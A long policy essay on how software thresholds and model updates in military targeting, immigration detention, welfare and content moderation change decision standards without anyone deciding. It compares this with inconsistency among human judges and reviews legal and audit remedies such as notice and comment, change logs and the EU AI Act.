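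To keep people in control, a 1987 US law allows such systems to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". But nobody has defined an affirmative decision, and Bode and Watts argue that the army could comply with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced the crews' training and experience. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

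Bode and Watts chose their four systems because the systems had failed, so the cases can't show how often crews elsewhere successfully overrule the software. Air defense crews also face time pressure that was mostly absent from targeting in Gaza. A crew may have only seconds to stop a ballistic missile, while an officer deciding whether to bomb a junior militant at home usually has longer. If 20 seconds became the normal time for that decision in Gaza, the reason was the number of targets.

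### Does the commander still decide?

The strongest objection to Bode's argument is that people still make all of these decisions under military law. The laws of war require officers overseeing a strike to conclude that the risk to civilians is proportionate to the target's military value, and to take all feasible precautions. The IDF says its commanders make this judgment with all the information available before the strike. Rules of engagement also limit who may approve which strikes. On this view, software is one more source of intelligence, and a commander who approves a bad strike based on its output is as responsible as one who trusted a bad informant.

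Commanders can also take back control that they have given away. After the 2003 shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorization from the Air Force before firing. Ballistic missiles leave so little time that one expert said the change "took Patriot out of the fight". But accepting that drawback was an explicit decision, which a purely unspoken norm would not have allowed.

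This objection is convincing about responsibility, since a commander who approves a strike cannot blame a score. It is less convincing about who sets the standard, because a commander can approve each strike without choosing the threshold. A commander who receives a name and an estimate of three civilian deaths can judge whether three deaths are proportionate. But they can't tell from the file whether the name was on last week's list or appeared only after an officer lowered the threshold that morning. They also can't tell whether the estimate came from watching the house or from phone signals in the surrounding blocks. RUSI similarly argues that both the analyst and the commander must understand how a model arrived at a target and at its level of certainty.

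A rule that assigns the decision to a superior can also fail under time pressure. In January 2020, an Iranian air defense crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. The rules required the operator to get permission from higher command. According to Iran's account, he tried, but the message did not get through, and he had about ten seconds to interpret the data before he fired without permission.

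### American targeting in 2025 and 2026

The United States has moved toward using such software more. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that it displayed information about it, so the figure does not show how many targets Maven found.

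The new funding status is a deliberate choice to keep using Maven, but it does not set a threshold or an acceptable error rate. The commentary criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would set a tolerance for a whole campaign, which limits on single strikes cannot do. For two days, Israel had a crude tolerance of this kind, a limit of 500 endangered civilians a day.

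A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, drew wider attention to these concerns. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This outsider's opinion does not establish that software selected the school. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

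Supporters of AI targeting argue that it protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. If that were true, a military might reasonably accept less human review. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with the technology in Somalia. He found that civilian harm had increased and saw no evidence that AI had reduced it. The software did not necessarily cause the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know, for each strike, what the software contributed and what limit on civilian deaths was in force.

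## Do human decision-makers hold their standards any steadier?

Rule changes that nobody decided on would be a weak argument against automation if the people software replaces let their standards shift just as much. People certainly differ from one another. American immigration judges all apply the same federal asylum law, and clerks assign cases to them at random. Yet *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reports that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. The study covered 140,000 decisions by 225 judges and another 133,000 by asylum officers. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%.

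Presumably nobody with authority over asylum law chose any of these rates. The rates differ between judges, but those differences become changes over time when staff move. If one Miami judge retires and the other takes over the cases, applicants face a different rule in practice under the same law.

Approval rates can also hide disagreement, because two judges who each approve 10% of claimants may approve different people. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, separated the two problems using Canadian refugee appeals. In Norris's model, a judge approves a claim if

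r > γ + e,

where r is the strength of the case, γ is the judge's personal threshold, and e is the judge's error in reading that case. A severe judge has a high γ. An inconsistent judge has widely scattered errors. In Canada, one judge decides whether a claimant gets a full hearing, and a judge then rules on the case after that hearing. If two first-stage judges let through the same number of claimants but one judge's claimants win more often at the hearing, that judge was better at picking strong cases.

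Judges with the same approval rate disagreed about 13% of all claimants. A colleague with the same approval rate would have rejected 58% of the claimants the average judge approved. These figures imply that out of 1,000 claimants, a judge would approve roughly 115, and the colleague would reject about 66 of those and approve about 66 others.

### The same judge at another time

The judges Norris studied also changed as they worked. They became much more consistent during their first year and kept improving for at least ten years. In their first five years, they were less consistent when they had more cases. A busy year or a wave of new appointments could therefore affect which refugees got a hearing, without anyone changing the rules.

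*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 21 bail magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decided whether defendants could go home without paying cash bail. On similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. Magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all the cases studied, so two people deciding at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. Different magistrates agreed less often than that on the matched cases, so those cases were probably not typical, and the gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure alone.

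Some of the apparent inconsistency may also have had good reasons. The researchers checked a sample of rulings that no simple formula could predict. Every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate mentioned but the data lacked.

Other influences are harder to defend. Slaw's *Variability in Judgments* (2021) reports a finding from the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman and others, that American asylum judges were 19% less likely to approve an applicant after approving the previous two. A better-known study found that parole boards grew harsher through a session and more lenient again after a meal break, but researchers dispute it. If such effects are real, a reader could not detect them from a single case file.

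### What software makes easier

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that software is fairly compared with actual human officials, not with a perfect one. A single program can apply the same standard across a whole country. If it is biased, correcting it may be easier for an agency than retraining thousands of staff. They also cite research suggesting that machine learning could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime.

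Software can also make a change in the standard measurable. The hypothetical benefits office could run last year's 10,000 claims through the old and new versions of its model and list every claimant whose result changed. It can't run the same test on an officer, who may remember the files and has had another year's experience. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) cites a 2018 article by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein and argues that automation in this way brings a transparency that many older systems could not offer.

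Coglianese and Lai go further and argue that automation forces an agency to be explicit, because a machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal. But the goal given to the system may differ from the agency's own. Allegheny County's model, for example, predicts court-ordered removals as a proxy for harm to children. An agency that gives a language model its policy manual doesn't have to state a mathematical goal.

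Researchers can also infer the rules people follow from records of their decisions. Manchanda and colleagues set aside the rulings that no simple formula explained. They could then reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates with a few yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. Neither had published a rule about young people, but an analyst could find one in the data, as someone would have to do with the benefits office's model.

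An agency can write an explicit rule without machine learning. After criticism that its disability decisions were inconsistent, the US Social Security Administration introduced a printed grid. An official established the facts about a claimant's disability and past work, then read the answer off the grid. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in 1983. But it did not end the inconsistency. Engstrom notes that some of the agency's adjudicators grant benefits 10% of the time and others 90%.

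### Delegation as a cure for drift

Delegation can lead to change that nobody decided on, but *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) shows how it can also prevent drift, the kind of change Hacker described, in which a fixed law has new effects because circumstances change.

In the model, the outcome of a policy is x = p + ω, where p is the policy and ω is the state of the world. The state ω starts at 0, then moves up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability. Each legislator's loss in each period is the squared distance between the actual outcome and the outcome they want.

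In one of their examples, a legislator on the left wants an outcome of 0, one on the right wants 2, and the existing law produces 1.5. The world then shifts by 0.5 in either direction, so if the law stays the same, the outcome in the second period will be 1 or 2. The left legislator's expected loss over the two periods is 1.5² + (1² + 2²)/2 = 4.75, and the right legislator's is 0.5² + (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.75. Because both dislike uncertainty, letting an agency adjust the policy to keep the outcome at 1.5 reduces their losses to 4.5 and 0.5.

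The legislators could not get this result by promising to update the law themselves, because once the world has moved, one of them prefers the new outcome and blocks the correction. The agency can make the correction without their agreement. The arrangement works only if both legislators can tolerate the agency's preferences, which in this example means the agency must want an outcome between about 1.39 and 1.54. In the full model, legislators usually smooth out only part of the drift, because those who control the agenda get a better deal for themselves by limiting the agency's freedom.

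The agency in this model sees the change and adjusts the policy to keep the outcome it wants. The benefits office's program was more like the fixed law, because its threshold stayed at 70 while its claimants changed. If a legislature delegates to an agency so that someone can respond to events, the drift can return when the agency leaves the decision to a fixed threshold.

Retraining does not necessarily fix this, because it adapts the model to new records without any instruction to keep the odds at a level the director would accept. Software that recalculated its own threshold, as Sculley and colleagues suggested, could behave more like the agency Callander and Krehbiel describe.

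### Shifts that cancel out and shifts that don't

Suppose the benefits office has 100 officers, each with a personal threshold that shifts by about 5 points from year to year. If the shifts are independent, the office average moves by only about 5/√100, or half a point, because some officers get stricter while others get more lenient. A software update that moves the effective threshold by 5 points moves it for every claimant at once.

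This steadiness appears only in the totals. A Colombian whose case went to the strictest judge in Miami was not helped by another judge's leniency. Changes in individual people's standards also cancel out less if those people share managers, training and newspapers. Dutch childcare-benefit officials, for instance, shared one harsh reading of the law. If the standards of 100 officers each shift by about 5 points, and the correlation between any two officers' shifts is 0.2, the office average moves by 5 × √(0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 2.3 points. Hiring more officers would barely reduce that.

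Disagreement among human decision-makers does give people who lose a chance of a different view on appeal, whereas the user who posted the Al-Shifa video appealed to software that relied on the same kind of score as the original decision. Disagreement also produces evidence. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could detect the disparities because many judges had decided comparable cases. If one program had decided them all, there would have been a single approval rate and no others to compare it with.

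People who want more consistency don't necessarily want to enforce it. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, but rejected quotas for judges. The immigration law expert Stephen Legomsky cautioned against drastic responses in a reply to their study (Washington University in St. Louis, *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, 2008).

### Asking for reasons

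People can explain a decision, and a claimant or a manager can argue with the explanation. The law professor Eric Posner raised this point in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Language models write plausible legal arguments, but Posner said it is unclear whether those arguments produced the decision.

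Human explanations have a similar weakness. Posner described a gap between how judges justify decisions in public and how they make them. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who had seen a risk score gave risk more weight, apparently without noticing. An officer asked why they suspended a payment may therefore give a reason that is easy to challenge, but their answer won't reliably show that they have become stricter since last year.

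### People and language models on the same cases

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports experiments in which laypeople, legal professionals and three language models decided identical cases, making about 50,000 decisions in total. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's, and the models were also more rigid. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored whether the result was just, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the law. People kept weighing both law and justice under either instruction.

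An employee who changed a few words of a prompt could switch an AI from one standard to the other in every case, while human staff given the same new instruction would probably shift only partway. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the best ones, so newer models might balance the two standards better.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found the same rigidity when they gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already considered. Precedent strongly affected the model, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, which had influenced the judges, did not. Posner also described an experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply, in which the judges were inconsistent and made occasional mistakes, while the models followed the rules every time.

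Models can also agree with each other and still judge differently from people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people grade legal reasoning about European human rights cases. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But each model's grades matched the average human grade only weakly.

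A Polish study shows how this could change a welfare rule. Polish boards decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care, which depends partly on whether the person can meet their "basic life needs" without help. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models. The two professions rated the people's abilities similarly, but the psychologists approved care in an average of 5.4 cases out of ten, and the physicians in 3.7. Most physicians took basic needs to mean things like eating and dressing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships.

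Most of the models read the phrase as the physicians did and approved care about as often. The comparison of approval rates is rough, because the samples were small and each model judged twice as many cases as each expert. Still, a board that replaced its mixed panel with one of these models could settle a disagreement between two professions in favor of the narrower reading without anyone having chosen it. Its decisions might then look more consistent.

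The models' consistency also has limits. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. A model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time and with other models 76% of the time, so which model an agency buys can matter more than random variation. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal spelling and slang to the text the models judged. The most robust model changed about 2% of its verdicts, but a Llama model changed 12%. An agency using a less robust model could treat two claimants with the same facts differently because one writes less formally.

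### Who looks at the old version?

Engstrom writes that an automated system can be biased at scale but is also "perfectible at scale", because one correction applies to every case. The Social Security Administration built a team of lawyers and technologists whose software checks adjudicators' draft decisions for errors. But thousands of smaller government bodies lack the staff and money to oversee the systems they buy.

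An agency can rerun old cases to measure a change in its software only if it has kept the old model, its settings and the data, and if someone decides to look. For an agency with no access to its own algorithm, like most of those that Brauneis and Goodman asked, such a change is no easier to measure than a change in a judge's mood.

Researchers could test whether officials or software hold a standard more steadily by randomly assigning incoming cases to one or the other for several years, with the usual staff turnover and software updates. Every few months, they would slip the same old files, with the names changed, into both streams. They could then measure how much the verdicts on those files varied at any one time and how far the average verdict moved over the years, and check whether anyone with authority had approved the change.

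None of the studies described here followed both people and models over time on the same task. Norris followed judges as they gained experience, and Guo and Sunkavalli followed models from one version to the next, but they studied different tasks. The experiments that gave people and models the same cases did so at only one point in time, so they measured how much each group varied but not how much its standard changed.

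## When does the law treat a software change as a change of rule?

For some rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a U.S. federal agency to publish the proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and justify the final version in a statement that responds to the significant comments. An agency that does all this could hardly change a rule without knowing it, but agencies rarely think of a new software setting as a rule.

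### Which rules need public notice

Agencies must use notice and comment for rules that create new rights or duties, known as legislative rules. They can skip it for rules about their own organization and procedure, and for guidance on how they read the law. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) explains the difference with an example about gas stations. A federal statute bans deceptive trade practices. If the Federal Trade Commission issues guidance that a pump without an octane rating is deceptive, it still has to prove in each court case that the missing rating deceived people. If it makes the same rule through notice and comment, it only has to prove that the rating was missing.

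Courts also look at whether a supposed guideline is binding in practice. This matters for risk scores, which an agency could call guidance too, since an officer makes the final decision. A judge's opinion in a New York detention case, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020), lists several examples. In one from 1994, the Federal Communications Commission had used a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. In another, from 1988, an agency had made four exceptions in 100 cases. This test suits software well because an agency's records can show how often its staff override a recommendation.

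Two other principles in the opinion matter here. Agencies generally have to follow their own regulations, so someone can challenge software that departs from a regulation without first proving that the agency adopted a new rule. And an agency that changes its policy has to give reasons, which ordinarily means it must "display awareness that it is changing position", as the Supreme Court put it in 2009. An agency can't meet that requirement if it changes its policy without deciding to.

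Such a change is hard to challenge in court. Judges review only final agency action, which must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. If the hypothetical benefits office were a federal agency and its supplier retrained the model, a claimant could at least point to the new version. But if short contracts spread through the town while the office kept using the old model, a judge might well find no action to review. A claimant could still challenge an individual suspension, but that might not reveal that the standard had changed for everyone.

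### The missing "release" recommendation

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a risk tool for people in the custody of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the tool was supposed to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others. The plaintiffs in the New York case said the tool could at first recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation around 2015 and the release recommendation on June 5, 2017.

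Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions before and after that date. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. Before the change, officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Afterward, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered someone's release.

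Officers could still legally release people in every case where the law gave them discretion. But the tool's advice to detain was close to binding in practice, so there is a strong argument that the change needed public notice. Hausman describes it as a policy decision that ICE carried out through software. Whoever removed the release option must have realized that it concerned who gets released, so this was a deliberate decision that ICE did not publish.

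The estimate covers more than the effect of the missing option. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and Hausman could not separate the effect of changed flight-risk scores from that of changed recommendations. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* traces the change in releases to February 2017, when officers began to depart from the tool's recommendations, four months before the software changed. This doesn't refute the estimate, which concerns the sudden drop in June, but it means the software cannot explain the whole decline over those years.

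### What the New York court decided

The decline in New York was much steeper. From January 2013 to June 5, 2017, ICE's New York office released about 16% of the people it arrested and set bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released fewer than 2% and set bond for four people out of nearly 7,000. Even among people the tool rated low risk for both flight and danger, the share detained without bond rose from 53% to 96%.

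The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders sued in *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleging that the office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) argued, among other objections, that such a policy required notice and comment. ICE replied that no such policy existed and that officers considered each person individually, noting that a supervisor made the final decision after using the risk tool.

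Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, because ICE could not credibly dispute what its own data showed. He also noted that ICE had acknowledged that such a policy would be inconsistent with immigration law, at least without notice and comment. In spring 2020 he ordered the New York office to stop using release standards stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017.

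This was a preliminary ruling about one office's policy. Hellerstein treated the changes to the tool as background and did not decide whether the changes themselves required notice and comment. The ruling is still useful to anyone challenging a software change, because it shows that a judge can infer a policy from outcomes even if nobody produces a memo and officials deny the policy exists.

Restoring the old standard was harder. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (March 2022) announced that ICE had agreed in a settlement to make individual decisions. In 2025 Hellerstein found that the office was violating the settlement. Newsday reported that over nearly three years, ICE had released 0.8% of the people covered and set bond for 0.4%. Hellerstein ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Bronx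 Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that he extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

### When software enforces a rule that already exists

A less clear-cut case is the US Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes examiners through the five steps of a disability decision and produces a document explaining the result. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency wanted the tool to make these explanations more consistent. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, points out that judges who review a decision rely on this document. If the software gives examiners no way to enter a line of reasoning, the judge won't see it and will have no reason to ask why it is missing.

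Talbert's main example is from the agency's disability grid, a set of medical-vocational rules. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency stopped examiners from inadvertently letting rule 204.00 "direct" a decision, or settle it by itself. Talbert sees this as a change in how the legal standard worked, which the agency made by configuring the software instead of amending the regulation.

But the agency's staff manual contains the same restriction. The Social Security Administration (2024) explains that Rule 204.00 never directs a decision because it involves limitations other than physical strength. Examiners may use it only as a framework for their own judgment. If the agency already held this position when it changed eCAT, the change prevented a mistake and brought the operating rule closer to the written one. Requiring public comment on such changes would make errors harder to correct.

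Talbert acknowledges that the ICE example is stronger, because ICE removed an outcome and not just a way of reaching one. The concern about what judges can see still applies to any tool that writes the official explanation. The Social Security Administration has since been moving to a newer system, and in February 2025 it removed references to "eCAT or legacy systems" from one section of its *Program Operations Manual System* (2025).

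### Home-care hours in Arkansas

States have their own versions of the federal law, and people with disabilities in Arkansas used their state's version to challenge an algorithm. The state's Department of Human Services had relied on nurses to assess how many hours of help people needed at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The people who sued said they lost an average of 43% of their hours when the department switched to the algorithm.

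In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a lower court's order temporarily stopping the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours. It did not decide whether the rule was valid, although the case is sometimes remembered as striking down the algorithm. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the lower court had properly found that the cuts would cause irreparable harm and had not abused its discretion in finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The plaintiffs also did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

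The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, issued that ruling on May 14, 2018. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), he found that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting the rules that allowed the formula. He barred it from using the formula until it had adopted those rules properly.

Later that week, state legislators approved an emergency rule that let the department continue. State law allows emergency rules without public notice in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to public health. Griffen held the department in contempt of court, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. But in 2019 the state supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The court concluded that the department had complied with Griffen's order by adopting the emergency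 rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The department lost because it had given too little notice, then kept its formula by adopting a rule with no notice. The first order did protect the plaintiffs' hours for a time, and the litigation forced the department to defend its formula in public. But a notice requirement controls how an agency adopts a standard without guaranteeing a better one, and emergency exceptions can weaken even that procedural protection.

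### Does a lowered threshold count?

Talbert proposes a test for when the design of a government system should count as a rule. Three conditions have to apply together:

1. Officials must use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
2. The design limits which legally permissible lines of reasoning officials can follow, across all cases.
3. That design shapes the official record that courts review.

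The test excludes minor interface changes, threshold adjustments and workflow refinements if they neither alter the available reasoning nor "materially affect outcome distributions". This sensibly keeps trivial updates out of rulemaking. But many of the changes that matter most to the people affected are threshold adjustments with large effects, such as the one British police chiefs made to face matching in 2024.

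Suppose the benefits office lowers its threshold from 70 to 60. It now catches 175 of the 200 people who misstated their income, instead of 160, but it also suspends payments to 1,325 honest claimants, instead of 640. This change materially affects outcomes, so Talbert's exclusion does not cover it, but it doesn't clearly pass the test either. Officers must use the program, and the program affects people's benefits. If the score goes into the claimant's file, the third condition may apply as well. The second condition is doubtful, because officers can still follow every line of reasoning they could follow before, although they have many more suspended claimants to consider.

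Talbert recommends that agencies consider notice and comment for changes that "significantly affect outcome distributions", but only for systems that already meet the three conditions. The same threshold change could therefore need public notice in a system with restrictive screens but not in one with a free-text box.

Suppose ICE had kept the release recommendation but set the maximum risk score for it so low that nobody qualified. The option would still be in the software, but the tool would never recommend release, just as it never did after June 2017. Talbert's second condition might treat this change differently from removing the option, whereas the older test of binding practical effect would treat them alike because it depends on what happens to people. The older test therefore seems better for threshold changes, although courts would still have to decide how large an effect is large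 enough.

### Giving reasons for a model that keeps changing

Even when an agency publishes a proposal, it may struggle to explain what it is proposing. Bell doubts that people would accept a law based on a correlation that makes no intuitive sense, even if the correlation predicted well. The benefits office could face this objection to its model's use of irregular pay.

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that agencies using an opaque model can still describe what it predicts, which records it learned from, how they tested it and how staff should use it. This information can serve many of the traditional purposes of giving reasons for a rule. However, it is harder to tell whether an opaque model will handle unusual cases well. Data scientists and the officials who know the subject may also struggle to understand each other, much as the policy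 team and the lawyers did over Australia's payment cancellations.

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, looks at a different safeguard. Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The note argues that an agency could pass this review by showing it designed and tested its model carefully, but the model could still produce irrational results later. In its example, the Social Security Administration uses a model to put weak disability claims in a slower queue. The model works well at first but eventually delays only claimants named Daniel.

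Many machine-learning models stay fixed until someone retrains them, so the note's claim that they evolve as they learn is too broad. But its proposed remedy doesn't depend on that claim. Agencies would publish regular reports on their models' error rates, decisions and strange results, and the public could challenge an agency's choice to keep using a model, not just its choice to adopt it.

This would also cover changes that involve no new software. An annual report would show, for example, that the benefits office was suspending more honest claimants than before. If the office then kept the model, a claimant could ask a court to review that choice.

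Under existing law, anyone can petition a federal agency to repeal a rule, and courts can review a refusal. But courts defer heavily to the agency in such cases, and the agency may have published too little for the petition to succeed. *Machine Rulemaking* calls new legislation the most direct solution but the least practical, given the gridlock in Congress.

### Would notice freeze useful systems?

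Agencies would have good reason to object if every update required notice and comment. If the procedure took a year and the supplier issued a new model every quarter, the office would always be several versions behind, and claimants would suffer from errors the supplier had already fixed. Staff might also avoid improving the system so as not to go through the procedure. Because the operating rule can shift when an old model stays in use while the town changes, just as it can when a new model arrives, a law that made updates too difficult could cause the kind of change it was meant to prevent.

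An agency could avoid most of this by seeking public comment on error limits instead of on each version of the software. The benefits office might propose that at least half of the people it suspends must have misstated their income, and that it will suspend no more than 4% of honest claimants. It could then install any version that met these same limits and seek comments again only if it wanted to change them. The office would have to check its results against the limits regularly, even when the model had not changed.

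The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

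The concept differs from the American test in what it protects. An unplanned update that doubled the number of honest people suspended could count if the system no longer met the act's accuracy requirements. But if the provider had listed thresholds from 50 to 80 as permitted settings, a move from 70 to 60 might not count, however many people it affected. A new assessment doesn't require anyone to consult the public, including claimants, about the new standard. If the claimants change but the system doesn't, there is no modification to assess, although the act separately requires providers to monitor their systems in use.

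The act as adopted applied these duties to high-risk uses such as welfare and policing from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start date for those uses to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on the duties will need to check which date is in force.

### Private companies

The AI Act covers private companies that provide or use high-risk systems, but American notice-and-comment requirements apply only to government agencies, so they did not require Meta to consult anyone before it lowered its threshold for Palestinians' comments to 25%. *Machine Rulemaking* suggests one reason to treat agencies more strictly: a faulty model at Facebook might show someone an irrelevant advertisement, while one at the Social Security Administration might deny them essential benefits. That comparison understates the harm platforms can do, because their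 software can also remove evidence of a possible war crime.

The gap matters inside government too, because agencies buy so many of their systems and, as Mulligan and Bamberger observed, often make policy through those purchases. A supplier that retrains its model has no duty of its own to notify the public, and the agency cannot give notice of a change it doesn't know about. An agency could require its supplier to tell it about each new version in advance and report how that version changes the decisions on a fixed set of old cases. The agency would then at least know when to ask whether the law required public notice.

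## What can change logs and threshold audits catch?

An agency could learn that its rule has changed by asking its supplier or by reading a change log, a dated record of each change to a system, including who approved it and why. It could also run a threshold audit to check where a threshold sits, who set it, what errors it now produces and whether anyone accepted those errors.

### What belongs in a log entry

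Software teams often keep some record of what they change, but "threshold 70 to 60, approved by operations" tells a director little about what will happen to claimants. If the hypothetical benefits office lowered its threshold, a more useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | From March 1, the program suspends payments at a score of 60 instead of 70 |
| Expected effect in a year | It catches 175 of 200 misstated incomes instead of 160, and suspends 1,325 honest claimants instead of 640 |
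| Approved by | The director |
| Reason | The office believes it is missing too many overpayments |
| Expiry date | August 31, when the threshold returns to 70 unless the director signs a new entry |

The expected effect is the most important field. Whoever fills it in has to test both settings on past claims first, and a director who has signed it can't later describe the change as purely technical. In this case the director would be agreeing to suspend 685 more honest people to catch 15 more misstated incomes, or about 46 for each one, and some directors would refuse to sign.

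The expiry date deals with exceptions that stay in place after they are no longer needed. It would have ended the office's forty-day review limit after six weeks, and a similar date would have required Meta to decide again whether to keep its lower thresholds for Israel and Gaza. It works best if the software restores the old setting automatically, because people forget dates written on forms.

Someone also has to notice a change before it can be logged. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes how banks' inventories of their models can miss a change when an employee edits an AI agent's prompt without going through the approval process, or when a supplier updates the underlying model. The paper proposes software that scans every agent's settings on a schedule and whenever someone edits them. The software records the model's version, the tools the agent can use, the systems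 it depends on and a hash of the prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word does. If an employee added "if in doubt, flag the claim" to the benefits office's prompt, the next scan would find a new hash, and the software could block the program until someone had tested the new wording.

A hash can't show whether an edit matters, since correcting a typo also changes the hash. The scan also relies on the supplier's system to report which version is running, so it would miss a model that the supplier had replaced under the same name. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their design only in a simulation with 17 invented agents. When one failed a test, the software blocked the six that depended on it and let the other ten continue.

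### What governments require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get approval for changes before they make them. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer should submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

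Such a plan is like a log that the manufacturer fills in beforehand, which suits software that changes often. The tests in the plan determine whether it keeps the standard steady. If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, small permitted shifts can add up, as they did for the supplier that allowed 2% more flags every quarter. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first reviewed would prevent this.

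As it stood in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required federal departments to publish an impact assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. They had to update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changed. High-impact systems needed approval from the department's most senior official, and very-high-impact systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments also had to monitor outcomes regularly and keep every released version of any proprietary software they used.

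It is less clear which changes count. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department needs a new assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities or changes which clients the system affects, but not if it retrains the system without significantly affecting how it functions. So a department would have to test a retrained model to find out whether it needed a new assessment. If the department tested only accuracy, it could treat the model as unchanged even though the model now flagged different people.

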